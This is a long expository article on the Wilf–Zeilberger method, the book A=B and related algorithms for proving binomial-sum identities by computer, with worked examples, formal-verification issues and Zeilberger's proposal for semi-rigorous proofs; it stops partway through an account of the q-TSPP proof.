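# The WZ method, the book A=B and Doron Zeilberger's case for automated proof

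## Combinatorial identities and the problem of proving them by computer

The WZ method is a procedure for proving equations about sums of binomial coefficients by computer. With each proof, the computer prints a short certificate that a reader can check by routine algebra. Herbert Wilf of the University of Pennsylvania and Doron Zeilberger of Temple University published the method in 1990. The standard account of it and four related algorithms is *A=B*, by Marko Petkovšek, Wilf and Zeilberger (1996; the free online text is dated 1997). Zeilberger concluded from the method's success that computers can take over whole areas of proof, and that mathematicians will one day stop insisting on complete certainty. How far either conclusion follows depends on what the programs can do, and they deal with a rather modest kind of equation.

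An identity is a statement A = B that holds for every value of its variables, such as (x+1)^2 = x^2 + 2x + 1. Combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging things, produces many identities because we can often count the same collection in two ways. Its basic quantity is the binomial coefficient C(n,k), the number of ways to choose k things from n. For example, four people form C(4,2) = 6 different pairs. When 0 ≤ k ≤ n, C(n,k) = n!/(k!(n−k)!), where n! is the product 1·2·…·n. Otherwise, C(n,k) is zero.

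Two old identities will serve as examples:

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,n) = 2^n

C(n,0)^2 + C(n,1)^2 + … + C(n,n)^2 = C(2n,n)

For n = 3 the binomial coefficients are 1, 3, 3, 1. They add up to 8, which is 2^3, and their squares add up to 1 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 20, which is C(6,3). One can check n = 4 and n = 5 the same way, but a proof has to cover every n.

### Proof before the algorithms

The sum of squares has a short proof by counting. There are C(2n,n) ways to pick a hand of n cards from n red cards and n blue ones. If the hand has k red cards, there are C(n,k) ways to choose them and C(n,n−k) ways to choose the blue cards. The second number also equals C(n,k), since choosing which n−k blue cards to take is the same as choosing which k to leave. So C(n,k)^2 hands contain exactly k red cards, and adding these numbers over all k counts every hand once, which gives C(2n,n).

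Petkovšek and colleagues, who give the same argument with letters in place of cards, call it "a really nice proof" and admit that a computer will struggle to beat it. The trouble is that it proves very little else. It works because somebody noticed that C(2n,n) counts hands and that colour splits the hands in the right way. Replace the squares by cubes with alternating signs, and there is still an identity:

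C(2n,0)^3 − C(2n,1)^3 + … + C(2n,2n)^3 = (−1)^n (3n)!/(n!)^3

For n = 1 it reads 1 − 8 + 1 = −6. The cards are no help here, because half the terms now carry a minus sign and the right-hand side counts ways of dividing 3n things into three equal groups. Someone has to find a new idea. With cubes and no signs, the sums run 1, 2, 10, 56, and for years people looked for a simple formula without finding one. They had no means of telling whether they had missed it or whether it did not exist. (It does not, in a sense that needs the definition of closed form given below.)

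According to Petkovšek and colleagues, mathematicians at first treated each identity "on its own merits", using counting arguments, algebraic devices and special tricks. In 1974, they recognized that a large share of binomial identities were special cases of a few very general ones, from a theory that Gauss had begun early in the nineteenth century. After that, a person with a troublesome sum could rewrite it in a standard notation and look it up in a catalogue. This took much less ingenuity, but if the search failed, it proved nothing about the sum.

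Even specialists could get stuck. When Roger Apéry proved that the number 1 + 1/2^3 + 1/3^3 + … is irrational, his argument needed the fact that the sums

b(n) = Σ C(n,k)^2 C(n+k,k)^2, over all k,

obey a certain equation linking b(n), b(n+1) and b(n+2). Chen, Kauers and Koutschan (2025), in *Creative Telescoping*, quote Alf van der Poorten's recollection that he and Henri Cohen failed to prove this in two months, after which Don Zagier did it "with irritating speed". The same task is now, they write, completely routine.

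### Terms, recurrences and two kinds of sum

Such sums suit a computer because their summands are hypergeometric terms. An expression F(n,k) is a hypergeometric term if raising n by one multiplies it by a quotient of polynomials in n and k, and raising k by one does too. For C(n,k), the factorials cancel and the two quotients are (n+1)/(n+1−k) and (n−k)/(k+1), which need only elementary algebra. By contrast, n^k is not a hypergeometric term, because raising n by one multiplies it by ((n+1)/n)^k, which has k in the exponent.

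A recurrence is an equation that links consecutive values of a sequence. For example, the recurrence f(n+1) = 2f(n) and the starting value f(0) = 1 determine the sequence 2^n.

*A=B* defines a closed form more strictly than mathematicians usually do, as a sum of a fixed number of hypergeometric terms. Both 2^n and 2^n + n! qualify, but writing a sum as n+1 terms does not put it in closed form, because the number of terms grows with n. The definition excludes some formulas that most mathematicians would accept. Ian Wanless's 1998 review, *"A=B" by Marko Petkovšek, Herbert S. Wilf and Doron Zeilberger*, gives the example of the number of ways to return hats to n people so that nobody gets their own. This number is the integer nearest to n!/e, but the book proves that it has no closed form under its definition. A computer proof that a sum has no closed form therefore rules out only formulas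 of the kind the book defines.

Telescoping means writing each term of a sum as a difference G(k+1) − G(k), so that everything cancels except the first and last values of G. Since k·k! = (k+1)! − k!, the sum 1·1! + 2·2! + 3·3! equals 4! − 1! = 23.

That last sum is indefinite. Its terms do not involve the upper limit n, and the sum equals (n+1)! − 1 for every n. In a definite sum, k runs over all values for which the term is not zero, and n appears in the term itself, as in the sum of C(n,k)^2. Calculus makes the same distinction between an antiderivative and an integral over the whole line. For example, e^(−x²) has no elementary antiderivative, but its integral over all x is the square root of π. Wanless found a discrete example while counting walks on a tree. His sum had no closed form when k stopped at n, but the same terms gave a neat one when k ran to 2n. Most combinatorial identities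 concern definite sums, and telescoping their terms directly usually fails.

### Knuth's exercise

In 1968 the computer scientist Donald Knuth published the first volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*. Exercise 63 in section 1.2.6 reads: "Develop computer programs for simplifying sums that involve binomial coefficients." Petkovšek and colleagues print it at the front of *A=B* with its difficulty rating, 50.

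Knuth rated all his exercises. The blog post *TAOCP* (2022) reproduces his scale: 00 for a question the reader can answer at once, 10 for a minute's work, 20 for a quarter of an hour, 40 for a term project and 50 for a research project, meaning an open problem. The edition described in the post gives a 45 to Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had already proved in the 1990s. Chen and colleagues quote the binomial exercise with a 46 instead of a 50, which still puts it among the research problems. They report that later editions omit the exercise because the problem counts as solved.

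### Who solved it

The first piece of the solution was already more than twenty years old when Knuth set the exercise. In her 1945 doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan, Mary Celine Fasenmyer, a Catholic sister, used linear algebra to find recurrences. Her supervisor, Earl Rainville, later wrote that people had until then looked for them by "essentially a hit-or-miss process".

Her method is easy to follow on C(n,k). Suppose that four neighbouring values satisfy an equation

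a·C(n,k) + b·C(n+1,k) + c·C(n,k+1) + d·C(n+1,k+1) = 0,

where a, b, c and d may depend on n but not on k. Divide by C(n,k), so that only quotients of polynomials remain, and clear the denominators. The result is a polynomial in k that must vanish for every k, so the coefficients of 1, k and k^2 must each be zero. That gives three equations for four unknowns, and a solution has to exist. It is a = c = −1, b = 0, d = 1, which is the rule behind Pascal's triangle: C(n+1,k+1) = C(n,k) + C(n,k+1). Now add this up over all k. Because the coefficients do not involve k, each piece turns into the full sum S, and S(n+1) = 2S(n). With S(0) = 1, the sum is 2^n.

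If four unknowns are too few, one tries a larger set of neighbours. Petkovšek and colleagues prove that this search always ends for a slightly restricted class of hypergeometric terms, and they give a bound on how far it has to go. But it can be slow in practice, and they warn that the cubes of the binomial coefficients would take "either an immense computer or immense patience".

Fasenmyer wanted recurrences for families of polynomials, not proofs of identities. Zeilberger connected the two in a 1982 paper. If a sum and its proposed value satisfy the same recurrence and agree for the first few n, they agree for all n. For the sum of squares of binomial coefficients, Fasenmyer's method produces n·f(n) = 2(2n−1)·f(n−1). A line of algebra shows that C(2n,n) satisfies it too, and both sequences begin with 1. This proves the identity without a counting argument.

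Bill Gosper had meanwhile settled the indefinite case in 1978 with an algorithm that either finds a closed form for an indefinite hypergeometric sum or proves that there is none. Zeilberger's papers of 1990 and 1991 introduced creative telescoping, which finds recurrences for definite sums, usually far faster than Fasenmyer's method.

The WZ method began when Wilf read one of Zeilberger's preprints. On his page *The Steele Prize of the American Mathematical Society*, Wilf recalls slowly realising that Zeilberger's recurrence would become symmetrical if he first divided the identity by its right-hand side. Zeilberger (1998), in *Doron Zeilberger's Response to the Award of the 1998 Steele Prize*, dates Wilf's excited telephone call to 11:05 p.m. on 24 December 1988. Their 1990 paper, *Rational functions certify combinatorial identities*, showed how to compress the proof of an identity into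 a single quotient of polynomials. A second joint paper, in 1992, extended the methods to sums over several variables and gave explicit estimates of how large the recurrences could get.

One gap remained. A recurrence is enough to check an answer that somebody has already guessed, but a person who starts with only the sum may get back a recurrence and no idea what solves it. Petkovšek's doctoral thesis of 1991 closed the gap with an algorithm that finds every closed-form solution of such a recurrence or proves that none exists. The sum of cubes shows the effect. Writing f(n) for the sum, the computer finds

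8(n+1)^2 f(n) + (7n^2+21n+16) f(n+1) = (n+2)^2 f(n+2),

which the values 1, 2, 10 and 56 duly satisfy, and Petkovšek's algorithm then proves that no closed form solves it. The long search for a simple formula had been hopeless from the start.

### The book and the prize

*A=B* brought these results together with programs for Maple and Mathematica, two commercial algebra systems. *Don Knuth's Foreword to A=B*, dated 20 May 1995, begins, "Science is what we understand well enough to explain to a computer." Knuth calls everything else art, and he judged that the evaluation of binomial sums had just passed from art to science. Long before, he had learned what he calls a tricky way to prove that the sum of C(2n−2k,n−k)·C(2k,k) over all k, which takes the values 1, 4, 16, 64, is always 4^n. The day before writing the foreword, he was working on the same sum with both factors squared. He saw no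 pattern in its values 1, 8, 88, 1088, but the program gave him a recurrence in a few minutes. This second case impressed him more because he had no conjecture for the program to confirm.

The reviewers quoted on the *Home Page for the Book "A=B"* were enthusiastic. One of them, according to the page, is Zeilberger's nephew. D. V. Feldman, in the library journal *CHOICE*, wrote of "the complete automation of a major industry within discrete mathematics". Wanless advised readers to throw out their catalogues of identities. His praise carries some weight because he had tried the software on a problem from his own research and had also explained where the definition of closed form falls short. But Petkovšek and colleagues mention being accused of taking the fun out of proving identities, and reply that they hope to have moved it to a different level.

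In January 1998 the American Mathematical Society gave Wilf and Zeilberger its $4,000 Leroy P. Steele Prize for a Seminal Contribution to Research for their 1990 paper. The citation, printed in *1998 Steele Prizes* (American Mathematical Society, 1998), calls the idea "remarkably simple" and credits it with changing the subject for experts and for outsiders who use the results. It quotes Knuth's foreword at length, and also George Andrews, a leading authority on a related class of series, who had recently proved a conjecture of Stefano Capparelli. Andrews said that the WZ method had guided him completely, even though he had not run Zeilberger's program, so the method had been useful to him as a way of thinking. In his reply, Zeilberger called binomial identities "hitherto a slum squared" in the eyes of the profession and said that Gosper deserved the prize even more.

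## How Zeilberger's algorithm and the WZ method prove an identity

Zeilberger had good reason to praise Gosper, because creative telescoping and the WZ method both pass a suitable expression to Gosper's algorithm, which then does most of the calculation.

### Gosper's algorithm

Gosper's algorithm takes a hypergeometric term t(k) and looks for a hypergeometric term g(k) with g(k+1) − g(k) = t(k). If it fails, no such g(k) exists.

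At first sight g could be almost anything. But dividing the equation by g(k) gives t(k)/g(k) = g(k+1)/g(k) − 1, which is a quotient of polynomials. So g is t multiplied by a quotient of polynomials, and Gosper found a way to predict its denominator. He wrote the ratio of consecutive terms as

t(k+1)/t(k) = (p(k+1)/p(k)) · (q(k)/r(k)),

where p, q and r are polynomials and q(k) shares no factor with r(k), r(k+1), r(k+2) and so on. This is always possible. Now put g(k) = r(k−1)·b(k)·t(k)/p(k), with b unknown. After some cancelling, the condition on g becomes

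q(k)·b(k+1) − r(k−1)·b(k) = p(k).

b has to be a polynomial, which Petkovšek and colleagues call a miracle. If it had a denominator, q(k) would share a factor with one of r(k), r(k+1), …, and p, q and r were chosen to prevent that. Comparing the highest powers of k on the two sides then limits the degree of b, and solving linear equations gives its coefficients.

For k·k!, the ratio is (k+1)^2/k, with p(k) = k, q(k) = k+1 and r(k) = 1. The equation (k+1)·b(k+1) − b(k) = k has the solution b = 1, so g(k) = k!, as in the telescoping example above. For k! alone, the right-hand side becomes 1. If b has degree d, the left-hand side has degree d+1 and cannot be constant. So k! does not telescope, and the sum 0! + 1! + … + n! has no closed form.

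Gosper's algorithm also fails on the binomial coefficients. For fixed n the equation is (n−k)·b(k+1) − k·b(k) = 1, and again the left-hand side has too high a degree. Yet the sum of C(n,k) over all k is 2^n, so Gosper's algorithm is not enough on its own for definite sums.

### Unknown coefficients

Pascal's rule gives a hint. Although C(n,k) does not telescope in k, the combination C(n+1,k) − 2C(n,k) does, because it equals C(n,k−1) − C(n,k). Adding it up over all k gives f(n+1) − 2f(n) = 0 for the sum f(n). Zeilberger's algorithm searches for such combinations in general. For a hypergeometric term F(n,k) it looks for coefficients a0, …, aJ, which may depend on n but not on k, and a function G with

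a0·F(n,k) + a1·F(n+1,k) + … + aJ·F(n+J,k) = G(n,k+1) − G(n,k).

If G is zero at both ends of the range, summing over k leaves a recurrence for f(n).

Gosper's algorithm can run with the coefficients a0, …, aJ still unknown because each F(n+j,k) is F(n,k) times a quotient of polynomials. Over a common denominator, the unknowns appear only in the numerator, which goes into p, so the polynomials q and r do not contain them. The equation for b is therefore linear in the coefficients of b and a0, …, aJ together, and one system of linear equations yields all of them. If the only solution is zero, the program raises J by one and tries again.

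Zeilberger (1991), in *The Method of Creative Telescoping*, calls this "Gosper's Missed Opportunity". Gosper had the algorithm for indefinite sums and had conjectured several strange definite identities. He could not prove most of them, and labelled them "True For All Practical Purposes". But he had no reason to expect a suitable G to exist in closed form. Zeilberger did, because he had been working with Joseph Bernstein's theory of holonomic systems (roughly, functions that satisfy enough linear equations), which implied that the search would end.

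### The sum of squares by creative telescoping

The sum of C(n,k)^2 is small enough to do by hand. Try J = 1. Since C(n+1,k) = C(n,k)·(n+1)/(n+1−k), the combination is

a0·C(n,k)^2 + a1·C(n+1,k)^2 = [a0(n+1−k)^2 + a1(n+1)^2] · C(n,k)^2/(n+1−k)^2.

The bracket is p(k). What remains has the ratio (n+1−k)^2/(k+1)^2, so q(k) = (n+1−k)^2 and r(k) = (k+1)^2. Gosper's equation is therefore

(n+1−k)^2·b(k+1) − k^2·b(k) = a0(n+1−k)^2 + a1(n+1)^2.

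If b has degree d and leading coefficient β, the highest power on the left is k^(d+1), with coefficient β(d − 2n − 2). This is not zero, because n is a variable and d is a fixed number. The right-hand side has degree at most 2, so d is at most 1. Put b(k) = α + βk and compare the coefficients of k^2, k and 1:

- (−2n−1)·β = a0
- (n+1)^2·β − 2(n+1)(α+β) = −2(n+1)·a0
- (n+1)^2·(α+β) = (n+1)^2·(a0+a1)

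There are three equations for four unknowns, so the solution is free up to a common factor. Choosing β = 2 gives a0 = −2(2n+1), then α = −3(n+1), and finally a1 = n+1. Thus b(k) = 2k − 3(n+1). Putting this back into the formula for g gives G(n,k) = (2k−3n−3)·C(n,k−1)^2, and the result is

(n+1)·C(n+1,k)^2 − 2(2n+1)·C(n,k)^2 = G(n,k+1) − G(n,k).

For n = 1 and k = 0, 1, 2, the left-hand side is −4, 2, 2, which adds up to zero as it should. In general G(n,k) vanishes for k = 0 and for k = n+2, so summing over k gives

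(n+1)·f(n+1) = 2(2n+1)·f(n).

This is the recurrence that Fasenmyer's method gave, with n replaced by n + 1, so f(n) = C(2n,n) follows as before. But her method first requires finding an equation that links the squares of six entries from three rows of Pascal's triangle.

### The same identity from a WZ pair

The WZ method needs the right-hand side in advance. Divide the identity by it, so that F(n,k) = C(n,k)^2/C(2n,n) and the claim is that F adds up to 1 for every n. It is enough to show that the sum does not change when n rises by one. So give F(n+1,k) − F(n,k) to Gosper's algorithm, this time with no unknown coefficients, and hope for a G that makes this difference telescope:

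F(n+1,k) − F(n,k) = G(n,k+1) − G(n,k).

If there is one, F and G form a WZ pair. Here the algorithm succeeds, and G = R·F with the certificate

R(n,k) = −k^2(3n−2k+3) / (2(2n+1)(n−k+1)^2).

A reader who distrusts the program can ignore how it found R. Dividing the WZ equation by F(n,k) and clearing denominators turns it into a statement about polynomials:

(n+1)^3 − 2(2n+1)(n+1−k)^2 = k^2(3n−2k+3) − (3n−2k+1)(n+1−k)^2.

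Multiplying out both sides confirms it. With the case n = 0, where the sum is 1, the proof is complete.

It is worth trying the numbers for n = 1. The values of F(2,k) are 1/6, 4/6, 1/6 and those of F(1,k) are 1/2, 1/2, 0, so the differences are −1/3, 1/6, 1/6. On the other side there is a small trap at k = 2, where R has a zero in its denominator and F(1,2) is zero. Cancelling the common factor first gives

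G(n,k) = −(3n−2k+3)·C(n,k−1)^2 / (2(2n+1)·C(2n,n)),

and then G(1,k) is 0, −1/3, −1/6, 0 for k = 0, 1, 2, 3. Its successive differences are again −1/3, 1/6, 1/6, and they sum to zero.

The variables n and k play matching parts in the WZ equation, so one can also add it up over n. For this pair, F(n,k) tends to zero as n grows, and the result is that the sum of G(n,k) over all n ≥ 0 equals −1 for every k ≥ 1. For k = 1, after multiplying by −2, this reads

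1 + 2/3 + 7/30 + 1/14 + … = 2,

where the general term is (3n+1)/((2n+1)·C(2n,n)). Petkovšek and colleagues call such a by-product the companion identity. They admit that many companions are messy, but none of the other algorithms produces them.

### When the search has to succeed

Zeilberger's algorithm raises J until it finds something, so it is only useful if the search stops. The theorem that settles this concerns proper hypergeometric terms. These have the form

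P(n,k) · x^k · (product of factorials (an+bk+c)!) / (product of factorials (un+vk+w)!),

where P is a polynomial, the number of factorials is fixed, and the multipliers a, b, u and v are specific integers. The numbers c, w and x may be parameters. For example, 1/(n+3k+1) is proper because it equals (n+3k)!/(n+3k+1)!, but no rewriting brings 1/(n^2+k^2+1) into this form. The theorem states that for every proper hypergeometric term F there are a number J, polynomials a0(n), …, aJ(n), not all zero, and a quotient of polynomials R such that the telescoping equation holds with G = R·F.

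The proof begins with Fasenmyer's method, applied to the values F(n+j,k+i) for j from 0 to J and i from 0 to I. This gives (I+1)(J+1) unknown coefficients and one equation for each power of k. For proper terms, the number of equations grows linearly in I and J, while the number of unknowns grows like their product. Once I and J are large enough, the unknowns outnumber the equations, so a solution must exist. The argument fails for a denominator such as n^2+k^2+1, because every shift introduces a new factor.

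To get from there to creative telescoping, one replaces each F(n+j,k+i) by F(n+j,k) and collects the errors. Each error F(n+j,k+i) − F(n+j,k) is a sum of differences between terms at consecutive values of k, so it telescopes. The errors make up the right-hand side, and the left-hand side involves only shifts in n. The coefficients on the left might all cancel, but Petkovšek and colleagues show that starting from an equation with the smallest possible shifts in k avoids this.

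Since the theorem also bounds J, one can in principle prove an identity of this kind by checking it for n = 0, 1, 2, … up to a computable limit. The limit has to be larger than J because the leading coefficient of the recurrence may be zero for some n. If that coefficient is n − 100, for instance, the recurrence does not determine f(100), so that value needs a separate check. The general limits that Petkovšek and colleagues report are far too large to use.

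An identity can look suitable but fall outside the theorem. *How to do Monthly problems with your computer*, by Nemes, Petkovšek and colleagues, gives an example conjectured by Borwein and Bradley, with factors such as 4n^4 + k^4 in its denominators. Factorising them produces something very like a proper term, except that one of the multipliers is the square root of −1, and a proper term's multipliers must be integers.

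### Proving that there is no closed form

The recurrence may have order two or more. For example, the one given earlier for f(n), the sum of C(n,k)^3 over k, has order two: (n+2)^2 f(n+2) − (7n^2+21n+16) f(n+1) − 8(n+1)^2 f(n) = 0.

Petkovšek's algorithm, called Hyper, looks for a hypergeometric solution y(n). The ratio S(n) = y(n+1)/y(n) is then a quotient of polynomials, and Hyper writes it as

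S(n) = z · (u(n)/v(n)) · (c(n+1)/c(n)),

with z a constant and the polynomials u and v free of common factors. Substituting this into the recurrence shows that u(n) must divide the last coefficient and v(n) must divide the first one, shifted by one. That leaves a finite list of candidates. For the cubes, u and v can only be 1, n+1 or (n+1)^2.

The polynomials u and v must also have the same degree. Otherwise S(n) would tend to zero or to infinity, and one term of the recurrence would outgrow the other two. Since u and v share no factor, u = v = 1, and S(n) tends to z. Comparing the coefficients of n^2 then gives z^2 − 7z − 8 = 0, so z is 8 or −1.

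Suppose the remaining unknown, the polynomial c, has degree d. The highest powers of n cancel for either value of z, and the next highest have a coefficient proportional to d+1. This coefficient must be zero, so d would have to be −1, which is impossible for a polynomial. The recurrence therefore has no hypergeometric solution. A sum of several hypergeometric terms cannot satisfy it either. Petkovšek and colleagues prove that if such a sum satisfies the recurrence, then, once we merge terms whose quotients are quotients of polynomials, the sum contains a hypergeometric term that satisfies the recurrence alone. This completes the proof that the sum of cubes has no closed form.

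The sum in Apéry's proof behaves similarly. Write A(n) for the sum of C(n,k)^2·C(n+k,k)^2 over all k, which begins 1, 5, 73. The equation that van der Poorten and Cohen failed to prove in two months is

(n+2)^3·A(n+2) − (2n+3)(17n^2+51n+39)·A(n+1) + (n+1)^3·A(n) = 0.

Zeilberger wrote that it would have taken them "a few seconds" with his program. Hyper finds z = 17 ± 12√2 and no suitable c for this recurrence, so A(n) has no closed form and the recurrence is the useful answer. Speed matters here, but the program did not supply Apéry's idea of using these sums to prove a number irrational.

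### Choosing between the methods

The WZ method can't find the value of an unknown sum, because its first step is to divide the summand by that value. Zeilberger's algorithm followed by Hyper will either find a closed form or prove that none exists, provided that the summand is proper and the limits of summation are infinite or linear in n.

For a known identity the WZ proof is usually shorter, but no theorem promises that it exists. Petkovšek and colleagues report that it worked for all but a handful of the hundreds of identities they tried. It succeeds exactly when creative telescoping finds a first-order recurrence, and sometimes creative telescoping misses one. For example,

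Σ C(3k+1,k)·C(3n−3k,n−k)/(3k+1) = C(3n+1,n), over k from 0 to n.

The right-hand side, C(3n+1,n), satisfies a first-order recurrence, but the algorithm returns a second-order one for the left-hand side. There is no WZ certificate, but the identity is still easy to prove because C(3n+1,n) also satisfies the second-order recurrence and both sides begin with 1 and 4. Replacing each 3 with a 4 raises the order of the returned recurrence to four.

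Nemes and colleagues tested how much human help the programs need, using 27 problems about sums and recurrences that *The American Mathematical Monthly* had posed since 1978. They picked problems of the kind their methods handle, so the 27 are not a fair sample of the *Monthly*'s problems. Many needed no human help, but others still required someone to split a sum into even and odd terms or choose which variable the recurrence should run over. One double sum was solved only after Peter Paule noticed a special relation among the coefficients of a recurrence.

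### What the algorithms reach now

Apéry's proof uses a second sum that satisfies the same recurrence as A(n), and its terms contain another sum. They are not hypergeometric, so the 1991 algorithm does not apply to them directly. Later work has widened the class a good deal. Koutschan (2013), in *Creative Telescoping for Holonomic Functions*, surveys versions for integrals, multiple sums and many of the special functions of physics. One of the identities on his list connects the two sums of the previous pages:

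A(n) = Σ C(n,k)·C(n+k,k)·s(k), over k from 0 to n,

where s(k) is the sum of the cubes of C(k,0), …, C(k,k). Neither A(n) nor s(k) has a closed form, and the programs can prove the equation all the same.

*Complete Reductions and Idempotent Representations for RΠΣ∗-towers* (2026) treats creative telescoping for expressions built from nested sums and products, and *Symbolic Integration of Differential Forms* (2026) extends it to a class of integrals. For ordinary hypergeometric terms, *Order Bounds for Hypergeometric and q-Hypergeometric Creative Telescoping* (Huang, 2026) describes algorithms that first test whether a telescoping combination exists. If one does, they remove the parts that telescope from F(n,k), F(n+1,k), … and look for a linear relation among the remainders. They can leave out the certificate, which saves time when the certificate is much larger than the recurrence.

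Multiple sums are harder. According to *On the Summability Problem of Multivariate Rational Functions in the Mixed Case* (2026), the summability problem now has a solution for quotients of polynomials in several variables, but Gosper's algorithm still has no full counterpart for hypergeometric terms in several variables.

Even a single sum can require too much computation in practice. *The 1/3-phenomenon of placement probabilities of tilings in the semiregular hexagon* (2026) relies on Zeilberger's algorithm for part of its proof, but notes that with complicated expressions the computer may run out of resources before producing any output. *On Romik's rationality conjectures for critical percolation* (2026), on a model of random connections, uses the algorithm as a routine step. For a summand in three variables, the algorithm finds a two-term combination that telescopes, with coefficients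 of degree six and a G that fills several lines.

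## The cost of certainty and Zeilberger's proposal for semi-rigorous proof

Certificates can be much longer than several lines. Petkovšek and colleagues report that a certificate for one determinant identity contains a polynomial with about 850 terms. Few readers would check that by hand, but a computer algebra system can. Finding a certificate is harder than checking it, and a double or triple sum needs one for each summation variable, so the number of equations to solve grows quickly.

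*Definite Sums of Hypergeometric Terms and Limits of P-Recursive Sequences* (2017) notes that certificates typically take up more storage than the recurrences they certify, which is why newer algorithms can leave them out. But without a certificate, the reader has to trust the recurrence or check it another way.

### Zero divided by zero

*A=B* jokes that the reader's pet chimpanzee could check the final equation. In *Formal proofs of hypergeometric sums*, Harrison (2014) describes trying to check such equations in HOL Light, a proof assistant, and finding the book's instructions "much too glib". For example, the certificate for the sum of squares makes G = RF come out as 0/0 at k = n+1.

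A human reader can cancel the common factor first, but a proof assistant needs a rule for division by zero, and in Lean the result is zero. G(1,2) is then 0 instead of −1/6, and the WZ equation fails at n = k = 1, where the left-hand side is 1/6 and the right-hand side becomes 1/3.

*Automated Formal Proofs of Combinatorial Identities via Wilf–Zeilberger Guidance and LLMs* (Xiong, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses the sum of squares as its worked example and lists G(n,n+1) = 0 as one of the conditions to check. The correct value is −F(n+1,n+1), and G only reaches zero at k = n+2. This is an easy mistake to make, and it affects the paper's explanation but not its results, because Lean checks every proof the paper counts.

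Harrison's repair uses the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers between the integers. The proof assistant verifies the WZ equation at pairs of real numbers near (n,k) where no denominator vanishes, then takes the limit as these pairs approach (n,k). Such pairs exist as close to (n,k) as needed, because the excluded pairs lie on a list of curves, and even an infinite list of curves cannot fill a region of the plane. Harrison's examples then worked as in the book, apart from some manual work on the values of G at the ends of the range.

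Xiong and colleagues treat the awkward points as separate cases instead. For 46 of 100 textbook identities, an algebra system supplied a proof outline. The outlines broke down into 1,178 statements for Lean, or about 26 per identity, which is a lot for a proof that *A=B* prints on one line. A language model they trained for the task proved 864 of the statements, but this completed only 29 identities, because a proof needs all of its statements. The model proved five more identities without an outline, for a total of 34 out of 100. It has eight billion parameters, which is small for 2026, so this total doesn't show what AI in general can prove.

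Researchers have also formally verified Apéry's theorem that ζ(3), the sum 1 + 1/2^3 + 1/3^3 + …, is irrational. Chyzak, Mahboubi and colleagues ran descendants of Zeilberger's algorithm in Maple and treated the output as conjectures to prove in Coq, another proof assistant. Mahboubi and Sibut-Pinote give a complete Coq proof in *A Formal Proof of the Irrationality of ζ(3)* (2019). They call the recurrence shared by Apéry's sequences the crux of the proof. *A Formal Proof of the Irrationality of ζ(3) in Lean 4* followed in 2025.

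### Theorems with prices

In *Theorems for a Price*, Zeilberger (1993) predicts from the cost of certificates that natural identities will turn up whose complete proof is not worth the money. He proposes a cheap way to be almost sure of them.

For an identity in WZ form, finding the certificate means solving linear equations for the coefficients of its numerator. These equations contain n and perhaps other parameters, and solving equations with symbolic coefficients is very slow. Zeilberger suggests replacing the symbols with numbers. The system has more equations than unknowns, and a random system of this kind would almost never have a solution. If the system has a solution for several values of n, the identity is therefore very probably true.

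The sum of squares is small enough to show this. Put R(n,k) = k^2(α+βk)/(n−k+1)^2. For n = 1 the WZ equation gives

−3β = −1, −4α = 4 and 4(α+β) = −8/3.

The values α = −1 and β = 1/3 give 4(α+β) = −8/3, as required, so the system has a solution. Suppose somebody had guessed that the sum is (n+1)! instead of C(2n,n). Both sequences begin 1, 2, 6, but the next factorial is 24, while the true sum is 20. The equations for n = 1 stay the same because they involve only the ratio of 6 to 2. For n = 2, the wrong guess leads to the contradiction −6.3 = −6.75.

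Enough successful checks at numerical values of n would amount to a proof. If the equations with n left in have no solution, then some nonzero polynomial in n vanishes at every value for which the numerical equations do have one, and a polynomial has only finitely many roots. *Three Recitations on Holonomic Systems and Hypergeometric Series* (1995) credits Lily Yen, a student of Wilf's, with limits on how many special cases of an identity one has to check. Fewer checks than such a limit give only a probability.

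Zeilberger wanted theorems of this kind to state the price of the missing proof. If proving A costs p and proving B costs q, a theorem deduced from both costs p + q. That sum is an upper limit, since A and B may depend on the same unproved lemma. More importantly, the risks of error also accumulate, so a conclusion that rests on a long chain of nearly certain results can be much less certain than any one of them. Zeilberger would have paid for full certainty only in special cases, such as an identity known to imply the Riemann hypothesis. He thought mathematicians would eventually stop keeping track of prices and mathematics would become non-rigorous.

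Zeilberger's best-known illustration is an imagined abstract from about 2100 on Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. According to the abstract, the conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999, and settling it completely would cost $10 billion.

Going from identities to Goldbach's conjecture is a large step. For an identity in the WZ class, a theorem guarantees that the calculation will end with a proof or a refutation, so it makes sense to ask what the calculation would cost. Checking Goldbach's conjecture for many even numbers gives no such guarantee. Someone would first have to reduce the conjecture to a finite calculation, and Zeilberger only speculates that such reductions will appear outside the theory of identities.

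### Counting stacks of cubes

In 1993 Zeilberger had no natural example of a semi-rigorous proof. He and two Austrian-based colleagues found one fifteen years later, in a problem about plane partitions. A plane partition is a stack of unit cubes in the corner of a room whose columns never get taller as one moves away from the corner. It is totally symmetric if exchanging the three axes leaves it unchanged. In 1995 John Stembridge proved that the number of these that fit in an n×n×n box is the product of

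(i+j+k−1)/(i+j+k−2), over all 1 ≤ i ≤ j ≤ k ≤ n.

For n = 2 this is 2/1 · 3/2 · 4/3 · 5/4 = 5.

Around 1983 George Andrews and David Robbins had independently conjectured a finer formula, known as q-TSPP. Two cubes in a stack belong to the same orbit if swapping axes carries one to the other. A stack with m orbits has weight q^m. According to the conjecture, the weights add up to Stembridge's product with each whole number s replaced by 1 − q^s. For n = 2 this gives 1 + q + q^2 + q^3 + q^4, which matches the five stacks, since they have 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 orbits.

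Soichi Okada had shown that the conjecture follows from a formula for the determinant of a certain n×n table a(i,j). Write D(n) for the value that the formula predicts. The plan of Kauers, Koutschan and Zeilberger (2008), in *A Proof of George Andrews' and Dave Robbins' q-TSPP Conjecture*, was to find a function c(n,j) such that

- c(n,n) = 1
- Σ c(n,j)·a(i,j) = 0 for every i < n
- Σ c(n,j)·a(n,j) = D(n)/D(n−1)

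where each sum runs over j from 1 to n. By linear algebra, such a c carries the formula from n−1 to n, so it serves as a certificate.

They had no formula for c, so they computed its values for n up to 35 and looked for a recurrence with 440 unknown coefficients. Solving for these with q left as a letter was hopeless, so they set q = 2 and worked with remainders after division by a large prime. This showed that 110 of the coefficients were probably zero. They repeated the calculation for q = 3, 4, …, 150 and pieced the full coefficients together. With q = 2, the resulting recurrence correctly predicted further values of c up to n = 200. It also contained no whole number above 43, whereas an accidental solution would have had far larger ones.

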